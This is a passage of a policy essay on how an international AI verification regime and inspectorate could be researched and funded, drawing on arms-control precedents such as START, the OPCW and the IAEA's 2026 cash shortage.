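A government could turn verification tools on its own citizens, and the danger depends on what the tools reveal. A power meter that distinguishes training from answering users does not identify the users. But one of the mock agreements in IFP's contest would forbid using models for certain dangerous virology research, and checking compliance could mean examining what people ask the models. Funders can reduce this risk by starting with tools that measure only how much computation a site does and of what type, although these tools would not detect someone using an existing model for forbidden research.

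Getting a rival to trust the tools is a harder problem for a national programme. IFP admits that American government involvement might make foreign governments less confident in them, but thinks speed matters more. Its plan to have intelligence agencies attack the designs would make the tools stronger, but would also teach those agencies how to defeat them. Chinese officials would have to assume that the Americans had kept some flaws secret. The House committee's reference to "foreign adversaries" would not reassure them either, since it suggests monitoring of China rather than a mutual arrangement.

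Governments can also use research as a substitute for a decision. Funding it costs them very little compared with limiting their own AI industries, and officials who want to avoid saying yes or no, like Gallagher's undecided politicians, can always say that the tools need more work. The United States studied underground explosions for more than three decades before it signed a comprehensive test ban, which gives this objection some force. But the delay had many other causes, including the wish to keep testing new weapons, and cancelling Vela would not have removed them.

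A funder could make it harder to delay a treaty by stating in advance how well verification tools must perform. Under IFP's plan, the consortium would first set goals and dates. That would be a start, but it would not oblige anyone to sign a treaty once the tools met those goals.

Congress can fund verification research without a wider commitment to international cooperation. The House bill that may pay for verification frameworks would also cut American contributions to international organisations and peacekeeping by 69.5% from their 2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service.

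### The case for joint research

Letting the other side help build verification tools can reduce mistrust. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and raised money from private donors to carry it out. Within months, American seismologists had instruments running near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later the two governments held a joint experiment, in which each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured its yield on site with CORRTEX cables. The experience helped the two sides write the 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

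Joint research would probably be slower, so its value depends on how much trust it adds. Suppose a joint programme takes five years instead of three and costs $1 billion, split equally between two countries. Its tools would then be available for the last five of the next ten years, if an opening came. If taking part makes each side trust the tools more, and this raises the chance that the tools decide the outcome from 20% to 30%, each country breaks even if an agreement is worth $33 billion to it. That is a lower threshold than the $43 billion for a national programme that starts now. If taking part adds no trust, the threshold rises to $50 billion, and IFP is right to put speed first.

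China has good reasons to distrust a sealed American device, as its questions to Nvidia about back doors indicate, so the gain in confidence could well exceed ten percentage points. Governments could also do both by having national teams build prototypes quickly and publish the designs for others to examine.

A verification device that depends on a secret design would be of little use in a treaty, because the host would have years to study any device installed in its own data centres. This weakens an objection American officials might raise, that joint work would teach Chinese engineers how to defeat the devices. American export controls on advanced chips are a more practical obstacle. The two countries could begin with older chips, or with meters and network taps that sit outside the chips.

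IFP's mock treaty contest could admit teams from national AI institutes, which would make it resemble the exercises of the Group of Scientific Experts. The international network of such institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, and IFP wants it to work with China's equivalent. IFP also suggests that American and Chinese officials use their new AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would each accept, and whether they would rather inspect each other or rely on a third party. They could do this before either country had built a working prototype.

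## How the bill is divided among states and companies

An even split can work when two countries pay for joint research. An inspectorate is harder to fund because it needs money every year and may do most of its work in a few member countries. Negotiators have charged inspections to the visiting side, the host, or all members according to income, and have also funded them from a defeated country's oil exports. Who pays affects how many inspections governments request and how readily they accept them.

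### Visitors and hosts

Under the INF Treaty, who paid for a visit depended on its length. The host country paid to feed, house and transport short-notice inspection teams. When inspectors lived beside a factory, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, their own government paid for the whole stay, including the concrete, timber and telephone lines that the host supplied for the monitoring post. The host provided free parking and guards for visiting aircraft, but the inspecting country paid for fuel and servicing.

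START's negotiators kept this division. Under the 1991 *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the host paid for short visits. The inspecting country paid for its resident monitors' lodging, food, work space, utilities and most travel, while the host covered their medical care. Quotas limited short visits, so each side could roughly predict its spending as host. A permanent post cost far more, and charging the inspecting country gave it a reason to keep the team small.

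These rules did not cover the host's own precautions, such as the expensive American work to secure communications around Magna. Soviet inspectors had no financial reason to make those precautions cheaper. An AI treaty with the same rules would leave data centre owners to bear the cost of computing time lost to inspections.

START also had a system for settling accounts, set out in the US State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002). Every three months, each side listed the goods and services it had provided, in 18 categories such as aircraft fuel and lodging. If the two sides had provided comparable services in a category, neither paid. Otherwise, the side that had spent more billed the other for the difference. The two sides agreed on a price of $15,000 for each flight that took monitors to or from a factory. If Russia provided ten of these flights in one period and the United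 States provided six, the United States would owe $60,000.

Because similar services cancelled out, the two governments did not always have to agree on the dollar value of a night's lodging in provincial Russia. The system would suit a US-China agreement with equal inspection quotas. Without quotas it would work less well, because the United States has more large AI data centres and would probably host more visits.

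### Scales based on income

Treaties with many members usually divide their costs using the UN scale, which sets each country's share of the UN budget mainly by national income, with discounts for poor and heavily indebted countries. The United Nations' *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses* puts Germany's share for 2025–2027 at 5.692% and Afghanistan's at 0.005%. The United States pays the maximum of 22%, and China pays 20.004%, up from about 12% in 2019. No member pays less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency.

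The OPCW uses this scale for its general costs, adjusted for differences in membership. So does the test ban organisation, with two variations that could be useful for AI. A country that pays for monitoring stations itself can have up to half of its yearly contribution waived. Countries that host the 120 auxiliary seismic stations pay to run them. An AI treaty could give similar credit to governments that install approved monitoring equipment in their own data centres.

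The IAEA starts from the UN scale but charges members separately for safeguards, which account for €172.4 million of the €439.0 million that members owe for 2026, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), which converts dollars to euros at a rate of one to one. The United States, the largest contributor, has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% on the UN scale. The agency multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%, which gives Germany a base rate of about 5.48%.

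For safeguards, the agency then divides its 180 members into three groups:

- 26 members pay their base rate
- 122 "shielded" members have had a discount, which the agency is phasing out
- 32 "unshielded" members pay whatever is left.

Most categories of shielded members have now reached their full base rate. The last category pays 88% of its base rate, and its discount should end around 2032. A country in that category with a base rate of 1% pays about €1.52 million towards safeguards instead of €1.72 million.

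Shielding made safeguards easier for poorer countries to accept, many of which had little nuclear industry to inspect. It also concentrated the cost of any increase on a few dozen governments, which gave them a strong reason to hold the budget down. Phasing it out spreads the cost but gives more governments a reason to vote against an increase.

### Charging the country under inspection

The OPCW's *Article IV Chemical Weapons*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires countries that declare chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. They must also pay for inspectors to verify storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. The OPCW invoices them after the inspections, so it has to cover the costs in the meantime.

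For the United States, this charge varied a lot from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) reports that the United States paid €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018 (24% of its ordinary contribution) and €352,000 in 2019 (2%).

The rule gives countries a reason to destroy their weapons quickly, because they stop paying for inspectors once they finish. It could also discourage a poor country from joining the convention or declaring everything it has. The Council's power to make exceptions reduces that risk, as does outside funding, such as the money other governments provided for Syria.

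If two members already inspect each other's weapons thoroughly enough, the OPCW's Executive Council can limit the organization to complementary checks. All members then share the cost of those checks according to the UN scale of assessments. A similar clause in a wider AI treaty would let it build on inspections between the United States and China without charging other countries for duplicate work.

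A government could use challenge inspections to harass a rival at everyone's expense. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the Executive Council 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request. Stopping it takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, and neither of the countries involved may vote. If the inspection goes ahead and the Council later finds the request was abusive, it must consider whether the requesting country should bear some of the cost.

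The test ban treaty has a tougher rule, under which a state that makes an abusive inspection request can be required to pay for the preparations and can temporarily lose its right to request inspections. Neither rule has much of a record, since no state requested a chemical challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments already hesitate to make well-founded accusations, so an AI treaty should probably charge requesters only for clear abuse.

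Iraq had to pay for its own inspections. In 1991 the UN Security Council made it liable for the full cost of eliminating its banned weapons. Iraq could not freely export oil and refused early offers to sell limited amounts on the UN's terms, so for several years the inspectors relied on frozen Iraqi assets and help from other governments. Oil sales under UN control began in December 1996, and 0.8% of the proceeds went to the weapons inspectors. Sales totaled about $64 billion by 2003, so the inspectors' share comes to roughly $500 million.

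This arrangement gave the inspectorate a steady income that no parliament had to approve each year. But it did not secure Iraq's cooperation. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, while the oil money kept coming in. The arrangement also depended on a military defeat and sanctions, and neither the United States nor China would accept anything like it.

### Paying a rival to disarm

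In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the US Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the programme, which continued in Russia for two decades. The money paid for cutting up missiles, silos and bombers, and it helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons left on their territory.

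As a condition of American aid, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to investing substantial resources of its own, complying with arms control agreements and helping the United States verify that the weapons were destroyed. The money therefore bought access as well as disarmament. Much of it went to American contractors, which helped the programme survive in Congress.

A country that isn't paying has less reason to avoid waste. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. A larger Russian contribution might have exposed the problem earlier.

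Something similar might help an AI agreement with countries that host data centres but cannot easily afford to replace insecure chips. It would be less useful between the United States and China, because China can afford the equipment and would worry mainly about what it reveals. American legislators would also find it hard to defend paying for upgrades to Chinese data centres.

### Why large countries often pay more

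In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser asked why the United States spent a much larger share of its income on NATO's defence than its smaller allies did. In 1964 it spent around 9% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent less than 2%. They argued that defence against a shared enemy is a common good, which protects allies whether or not they pay for it. The largest member gains the most from defence and buys a lot of it for its own benefit, so smaller members have little reason to add more.

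The same reasoning applies to an inspectorate. Suppose a yearly inspection budget of *q* million dollars is worth 32√*q* million to a large country and 8√*q* million to a small one. Each extra million is worth less than the one before. The large country, acting alone, keeps paying until another million brings it only a million in benefits, which happens when

16/√*q* = 1, so *q* = 256.

The small country would have stopped at $16 million, so it pays nothing. The two countries together would gain most from a budget of $400 million, where 20/√*q* = 1.

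| $ million a year | Each country decides alone | Fixed shares of 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection budget | 256 | 400 |
| Large country pays | 256 | 320 |
| Large country's net gain | 256 | 320 |
| Small country pays | 0 | 80 |
| Small country's net gain | 128 | 80 |

If each country pays a share of the budget in proportion to its benefits, both prefer a budget of $400 million to any other. Olson and Zeckhauser found some support for this in NATO's shared infrastructure programme, where members paid agreed percentages and the large members did not carry a disproportionate burden.

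But the small country was $48 million better off when it paid nothing, so it will resist joining the scheme. The large country gains $64 million and could offer the small one other benefits worth $50 million to join. The IAEA's technical aid partly serves this purpose, which helps explain why developing countries want that aid to grow along with safeguards.

Actual payments fit the theory in several cases. The United States has provided most of the voluntary cash contributions for IAEA safeguards. It also paid for most of the early disarmament work in the former Soviet Union, although European countries were closer to the weapons. In 2002 the G8 pledged up to $20 billion over ten years for such work, half of it from the United States.

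The theory fits mutual inspections badly. American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at Magna gathered different information, each for their own government, so neither government could leave the work to the other. Each bought as much inspection as it wanted, so the United States paid for CargoScan while the Soviet Union relied on visual inspection. However, West Germany, which was within range of the SS-20, benefited from American inspections without paying for them.

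Olson and Zeckhauser also assume that every member wants more of the common good. But a government that intends to cheat wants weaker inspections, so it may press for a small budget even if its own share is tiny.

Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, inspections of Chinese data centres would mainly inform the United States and vice versa, while preventing a catastrophe would benefit every country. Other governments would therefore have good reason to support the agreement and leave the two countries to pay for it.

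### Options for an AI agreement

Curl proposes five principles for funding an international AI organisation:

- **Compulsory shares should reflect what members gain.** The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade.
- **Members in difficulty need flexibility, backed by penalties for others that fail to pay.** The physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees during its debt crisis.
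- **Core work should be able to continue without any voluntary contributions.** An AI organisation will probably have to make decisions that upset its members.
- **Formal rules should govern earmarked money.** They could require several donors for each project and limit any one donor's share of a programme.
- **The organisation should earn part of its income.** The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of standards.

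Curl's main suggestion for earning income is to charge audit fees. If about 45 leading AI companies each paid around $200,000 a year, the organisation would receive about $9 million, a small part of the estimated cost of an inspectorate. Raising $400 million this way would require almost $9 million from each company, about four times the $2.2 million that listed American companies spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial reporting rules. A flat fee of that size would also favour the largest developers.

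A fee on chips could raise much more. Assuming manufacturers sold 5 million advanced AI chips a year at $40,000 each, a charge of $80 per chip would raise $400 million a year and add 0.2% to the price. The fee would be fairly easy to collect because a few factories make most of these chips, and the payment records would help inspectors track where the chips went. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year already pay an international body directly, through contributions to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds.

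A chip fee would raise less money if an agreement succeeded in slowing chip sales. If sales halved, the inspectorate would have half the income but would still have to monitor all the data centres already built. The scheme would also depend on China to collect the fee on its own chips.

Compute is the nearest AI equivalent of shipping tonnage. Charging governments by declared compute would give them a reason to declare less, which is a problem for a treaty that depends on honest declarations. But the incentive would be weak. A $400 million annual budget divided among 20 million chips (again an assumed number) comes to $20 per chip each year, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

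If the host pays for inspections, the owner or government has an incentive to put its chips in fewer buildings that are easier to inspect. This would lower the cost of an AI inspectorate, which depends most on the number of sites. But the host would already be giving up secrets and computing time, and charging it for the inspectors could make it less cooperative.

### Dividing $400 million

An illustrative budget of $400 million a year is well within the range of estimates for an AI inspectorate. Dividing it in proportion to compute requires figures that governments do not publish. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance of the large AI clusters they could identify in March 2025, and China about 15%. Their data covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and the shares may have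 changed since.

The table assumes that all UN members join. In the last row, hosts pay $300 million for work at sites, split in proportion to compute, and members pay $100 million for headquarters, split according to the UN scale.

| $ million a year | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 88 | 80 | 232 |
| IAEA base rates | 100 | 77 | 223 |
| Share of compute | 300 | 60 | 40 |
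| Equal halves | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Host pays, UN scale for headquarters | 247 | 65 | 88 |

**The UN scale** would be familiar and quick to agree on. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses a version of it with a minimum and maximum share. Countries with high incomes but few AI data centres would object most strongly. Germany would pay about $23 million, while the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data centres, would pay between $2 million and $3 million. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has no share because it is not a UN member.

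Each state's share depends heavily on which states join. If only the United States and China joined, they would split the bill almost equally, with shares of $210 million and $190 million on the UN scale.

Dividing the bill by **shares of compute** would follow Curl's first principle most closely, but the United States would pay $300 million. Congress would be very unlikely to agree, since the House has already voted for deep cuts to contributions of this kind. Applying the IAEA's 25% maximum would cut the American payment to $100 million, but the other members would have to make up the difference. If they still paid in proportion to compute, China would owe $180 million, which it would certainly reject because it would be paying almost twice as much as the United States with a fifth as much compute.

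An **equal split** between the United States and China would give them equal status, which may matter more to both than the money. China could object that it would be paying as much as a country with five times its compute. If the United States complained about the cost, China could also point out that most of the data centres are on American soil. Other governments would pay nothing but could expect little say in how the inspectorate worked.

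Under **the host-pays rule**, the United States would again pay most of the bill and would probably pass it on to data centre owners, for whom it would be modest. If each site cost $2 million a year to inspect, a company with 20 sites would pay $40 million a year, compared with the $250 million in lost output from the earlier example.

For an agreement between the United States and China alone, START's method looks more workable than any of these scales. Each government would pay its own inspectors and settle the difference in services, so neither would have to fund an organisation that the other might control. A wider treaty would need a common budget. The UN scale with a surcharge on chips or compute would be a reasonable compromise, because it would make large AI countries pay more without charging the United States three-quarters of the total.

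### Does paying buy influence over findings?

An inspectorate's largest contributors could use their money to protect themselves from its findings. International organisations have some legal safeguards against this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, every member has one vote in the OPCW's conference, whatever it pays. The article also forbids inspectors from taking instructions from any government and governments from trying to influence them.

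Seats on the smaller governing bodies depend more on technology than on contributions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors go to countries chosen for their nuclear capability. At the OPCW, 16 of the 41 seats on the Executive Council normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. An AI treaty could similarly reserve seats for countries with a lot of compute.

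Large contributors influence who runs an organisation. In 2002 the United States, the OPCW's largest contributor, accused the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and led a successful campaign to remove him. An international administrative tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

Changing what inspectors report seems harder. The United States was also the IAEA's largest contributor in March 2003, when ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. This undermined part of the American case for the war that began less than two weeks later. One prominent case does not rule out quieter pressure, but here a large contribution did not guarantee a convenient finding.

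Voluntary contributions give donors more influence because they can choose what to fund. The IAEA's important donors include China and the United States, according to Carlson and Tilemann. Curl cites the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare Covid-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. This is difficult to prove, but a similar suspicion, even if unproven, could damage an AI inspectorate whose findings had to convince both the United States and China.

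The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would not use voluntary contributions to fund inspections. Compulsory contributions would fund the regular budget, and governments could contribute voluntarily to safety research and to helping other members build expertise. A 15-member council would approve challenge inspections by majority vote, with one vote each for the United States and China. This protects findings from the influence of large contributors, but it makes Congress even less likely to accept a compute-based scale, under which the United States would pay 75% of the money and have only one of the 15 votes.

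Who pays the inspectors' salaries can matter as much as who funds the budget. The first UN inspectorate in Iraq borrowed most of its experts from governments, which continued to pay them, and American intelligence exploited its access to the teams. Its successor, set up in 1999, hired inspectors as UN employees and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue. These inspectors had to answer only to the UN, but governments could still recruit informants among them.

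AI inspectors will face this problem with companies too. An $80 fee on each chip would give a developer little power over the inspectorate, especially if the developer could not choose who inspected its data centres. But few people have the technical knowledge to inspect them, and many of those people work for AI developers. If the inspectorate could not match their salaries, it might accept experts on loan. A developer would then still be paying these experts while they judged its rivals or its own declarations.

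## Why established inspection bodies run short of money

Fixing each member's share of a budget does not ensure that the budget is large enough or that members pay on time. On 8 June 2026, Rafael Grossi, Director General of the IAEA, told its Board of Governors that there was a "universal expectation" that the agency would verify any diplomatic agreement on Iran's nuclear programme (IAEA, 2026). In his opening remarks, he also warned the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), the State Department had identified two leading nonproliferation agencies as directly advancing American national security, yet both were reportedly short of US funding.

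### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

In the 1960s, international organisations were growing quickly as new members joined, and the Western governments that paid the largest shares of their budgets began consulting each other about the cost. This informal alliance became known as the Geneva Group. According to Carlson and Tilemann, it started to impose zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s, which meant that budgets could rise only with inflation. The policy later became zero nominal growth, which allows no rise even for inflation.

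The difference adds up quickly. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. If members froze it for five years while prices rose by 3% a year, it would buy only as much as

€442.1 million ÷ 1.03⁵ = €381 million

buys today, a cut of almost 14%.

| Years of frozen budget | Budget needed to keep up with prices (€ million) | What the frozen budget would buy at today's prices (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
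| 0 | 442 | 442 |
| 1 | 455 | 429 |
| 2 | 469 | 417 |
| 3 | 483 | 405 |
| 4 | 498 | 393 |
| 5 | 513 | 381 |

Over the five years, the agency would receive about €207 million less than if its budget had kept up with prices.

Such a cut is unlikely to fall evenly across the budget. Suppose that 70% of the budget goes on staff (an assumed share), and that the agency keeps the same number of people and raises their pay with inflation. The money left for travel, cameras, laboratory equipment and everything else would lose about 46% of its purchasing power in five years.

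Zero real growth can also weaken an inspectorate, because it makes no allowance for extra work. If the number of sites grew by 2% a year, a budget that matched inflation would provide about 9% less per site after five years, and a frozen budget would provide about 22% less.

Governments approve budgets that they know amount to real cuts. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated zero nominal growth meant real cuts, which could not continue without affecting the agency's work, and that safeguards would probably need more money. It still accepted the draft budget update for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". Members have made exceptions, such as the safeguards increase of 2003, but they have to negotiate each one separately.

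### The IAEA's cash crisis of 2026

Late payment can also leave an organisation unable to pay salaries, even when its budget is adequate. For decades the United States has paid many international bodies after its fiscal year starts in October, although most of the bills fall due in January. A body whose largest member pays in the autumn needs enough cash to get through the summer.

The IAEA had nearly run out of money before. In an earlier September, Grossi told the Board that it was very difficult to plan without knowing whether he could pay salaries in a month's time, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

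The latest crisis was visible by November 2025, when Grossi described a serious cash shortage caused by late contributions. The EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full. The agency's accounts for 2025 showed €124.2 million in unpaid contributions, nearly a third of that year's dues, which the EU (2026) called unprecedented.

According to the EU (2026), more than half of the IAEA's members, including some with the largest shares, had not paid that year's contributions by the time of Grossi's warning in June 2026. The secretariat had already looked for savings, including in staff benefits. The United States and China are together responsible for about 45% of the budget, and Carlson and Tilemann report that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time.

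Inspections did not stop completely after mid-August. Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September, and in November the agency said it was "fully prepared" to resume its other work in the country at short notice (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Some money may have arrived, or the agency may have postponed other spending. Continued inspections do not show that the two largest contributors have paid what they owe, and Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing on 9 September.

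### Unpaid dues at other bodies

The OPCW's shortage has done more visible damage. On 23 November its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of US arrears (Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026)). She had ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027. She said that, without the overdue money, this was the only way to avoid defaulting on the organisation's obligations (Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026)).

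The United States had paid only about a fifth of its 2026 OPCW dues by October, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). At a US share of 22%, the unpaid four-fifths would be about €14.6 million, or nearly three-quarters of the total shortfall. The United States can afford this amount, which is about five US cents per American.

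The suspension comes when inspectors finally have good access in Syria. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the new government has made important progress in dealing with the old chemical weapons programme since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The obstacle in Syria is now money, whereas in Iran it is access.

The United States has underpaid the test ban organisation more selectively. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed ratifying the treaty, stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring network. The network has some protection against unpaid dues because host countries pay to run many of its stations.

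The shortage extends beyond inspection bodies to the UN itself. In June a senior official warned that cash for the UN's regular budget would also run out in mid-August, according to the UN's *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*. At the end of September the United States owed $1.31 billion to that budget and $2.95 billion to UN peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The regular budget debt equals about 1.7 years of American dues at the 2026 rate. Some of the peacekeeping debt comes from a 1994 law that caps US payments at 25% of the cost, while the UN charges the United States 26.15%.

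### What the United States plans to pay

The United States has traditionally paid its dues to more than 40 international organisations from a single account. Congress gave the account $1.39 billion for 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration has asked for $292.42 million for 2027, a cut of 79%. The House bill would provide $799.7 million for this account and peacekeeping together. It would provide nothing for the UN's regular budget and would ban funding for the World Health Organization.

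A lack of appropriations probably does not explain why the United States has not paid its dues to inspectorates. At the exchange rate Deutsch uses, full American dues to the IAEA and the OPCW come to roughly $140 million a year, about a tenth of the 2026 account and nearly half of the administration's much smaller request for 2027. Officials could pay both bodies from either sum if they gave them priority.

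The administration has instead delayed or halted payments to some UN bodies and is withdrawing from more than 30, according to Legis1. The State Department told The Washington Post that it supports the OPCW's mission but continually assesses whether the organisation can spend taxpayers' money responsibly. That reason for withholding dues leaves the OPCW unsure what it would have to do to receive them.

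### Why governments leave useful bodies short

An inspectorate's successes are hard to see. If inspections reduce the yearly chance of a serious violation from 5% to 3%, a government that abolished them would still have an 81% chance of getting through a four-year term without one, compared with 89% if it had kept them. Advocates can point to failures more easily. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) begins with the thousands of people killed by chemical weapons since 1993.

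Each government can also hope that others will pay. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances predicts that small members will rely on large ones to make up the difference. In 2026, however, the largest members paid late, while many smaller ones paid in full. The theory describes governments choosing how much to give. Once a treaty has fixed the shares and the inspectors have a legal duty to continue, a large member can delay payment and expect at least some of the work to go on anyway.

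Paying late also gives a state an interest-free loan. If the United States paid €110 million in IAEA dues nine months late, it would save about €3.3 million in interest at an assumed rate of 4%. That saving alone is a weak explanation for putting inspections at risk.

Governments can also gain influence by paying late. In 1999 the Helms-Biden Act offered $926 million towards American arrears to the UN in return for reforms, including a smaller American share of the budget. In December 2000 the General Assembly cut the maximum share for any member from 25% to 22%, which gave later governments a reason to withhold payment too.

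Inspectorates have faced such pressure too. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, some members of Congress wanted to block money for the IAEA after the 2015 Iran deal, although the agency needed more to monitor Iran. Carlson and Tilemann call the current American and Chinese payment delays "bullying behaviour". But it is hard to tell deliberate pressure from slow administration, especially in China's case, because its government has not publicly tied payment to any demand.

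Some members may want weaker inspections. In October 2023 Russia, which other governments accuse of using chemical weapons, forced a vote on the OPCW's programme and budget for 2024–2025. The Executive Council approved the budget by 34 votes to 4, with China and Iran joining Russia in voting against it, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2024). Russia could not block the budget by voting against it, but a country that owes 22% of the budget can do far more damage by not paying.

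Finally, the officials who control spending often apply one rule to every international body, as the Geneva Group did regardless of their roles. American dues to inspectorates come from the same account as payments to dozens of organisations that Congress may like much less. An inspectorate can therefore lose funding because of a campaign against the UN, even if nobody objects to inspections.

This explanation has exceptions. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that American contributions to the Great Lakes Fisheries Commission continued at about the usual level in 2025, while many other bodies lost funding. The commission fights an invasive parasite that harms American fisheries, so particular people at home can see its benefits. An AI inspectorate would have few domestic defenders of this kind unless companies valued it as a check on their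 competitors.

### Restraint, voluntary money and neutrality

The largest contributors have reasonable arguments for limiting budgets. They pay most of the money but often have one vote each, and members that pay very little can vote for new programmes at almost no cost. A budget limit also pushes managers to find savings they might otherwise avoid. When the IAEA was spending most of its safeguards budget on Germany and Japan, a contributor could fairly ask it to use the money better before requesting more. The EU regards repeated freezes as harmful but still wants the agency to keep looking for efficiencies.

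Voluntary contributions let these governments pay for work they consider vital without agreeing to a larger budget for everything else. The money can arrive quickly, as it did for Syria in 2013, and a donor can stop paying if the programme performs badly.

But combining a frozen budget with voluntary money changes what an inspectorate does, even if its total income keeps up with inflation. Suppose it has €100 million a year and divides it equally between monitoring country A and monitoring country B. After five frozen years at 3% inflation, the regular budget buys only what €86 million bought at the start. A donor worried about country A then makes up the missing €14 million and reserves it all for monitoring that country.

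| Purchasing power (€ million) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 50 | 50 |
| After five years, without voluntary money | 43 | 43 |
| After five years, with voluntary money | 57 | 43 |

No government voted to monitor country A more closely than country B. Even if the inspectors are fair at each site, country A could reasonably complain that a rival had paid for the extra monitoring. Carlson and Tilemann fear this loss of neutrality.

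A large member could withhold €14 million of its compulsory dues and offer the same sum as an earmarked gift. It would pay no more but would choose how the money is spent. This gives donors a reason to keep the regular budget short, which is a stronger objection than the mere existence of earmarks.

A total ban on voluntary money would also prevent some useful work. An AI inspectorate could sensibly let donors pay for training, research and equipment that inspectors use everywhere, but not for inspections of a particular country.

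### What would protect an AI inspectorate

An AI inspectorate would depend more on its two main members than the IAEA does on its own. Suppose that, of the illustrative budget of $400 million a year, the United States and China each owe $180 million and the other members together owe $40 million, all due on 1 January. One of the two then refuses to pay, and the inspectorate keeps spending its usual amount of about $33 million a month.

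| Arrangement | Months of full operation after the missed payment |
|---|---|
| No protection | 6.6 |
| Reserve of one-twelfth of the budget | 7.6 |
| Half the budget from fees that the defaulting government cannot stop | 9.3 |
| Reserve equal to one main member's yearly dues | 12 |
| All dues paid a year in advance | 18.6 |

**Reserves** are the simplest protection, but they are usually too small. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports this. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of the contributions missing from the agency's 2025 accounts. In the AI example, a reserve of one-twelfth of the budget would cover one extra month. A reserve of $180 million would last to the end of the year, but to create it, members would have to pay almost half a year's budget on top of their normal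 dues.

Rules for unspent money can also cause shortages. The UN long had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in. Suppose members approved a budget of $100 million but paid only $80 million, and managers cut spending to $75 million. A rule based on the approved budget would treat $25 million as unspent and return it, although the organisation had only $5 million left. *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly overhauled the rule on 30 June 2026. An AI treaty should calculate unspent money only from what members have paid in.

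**Payment in advance** gives the inspectorate the most time. The first year is the hardest, because members have to pay for two years at once. Governments could hold the second year's money in an account that neither main member controls, so that a change of policy in Washington or Beijing would not affect inspections for a year. An American government that pays its existing dues up to a year late might find this hard to promise.

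**Taking away votes** works slowly. IAEA members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears, and Carlson and Tilemann think this has prevented very long defaults. A main member of the AI inspectorate could withhold $360 million before a two-year rule affected it. The test ban organisation suspends votes after about a year, which is better, but the money runs out before then. Excluding the United States or China from decisions might also end the agreement.

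A more direct penalty would be to suspend the defaulting country's right to request inspections while routine inspections of its territory continue. The country would lose some of the information it joined the treaty to get. This penalty would not deter a government that planned to cheat, because such a government would welcome a weaker inspectorate. Refusing to pay is a way to stop inspections that attracts less attention than expelling the inspectors, so the treaty should let other members treat prolonged non-payment as they would a refusal of access.

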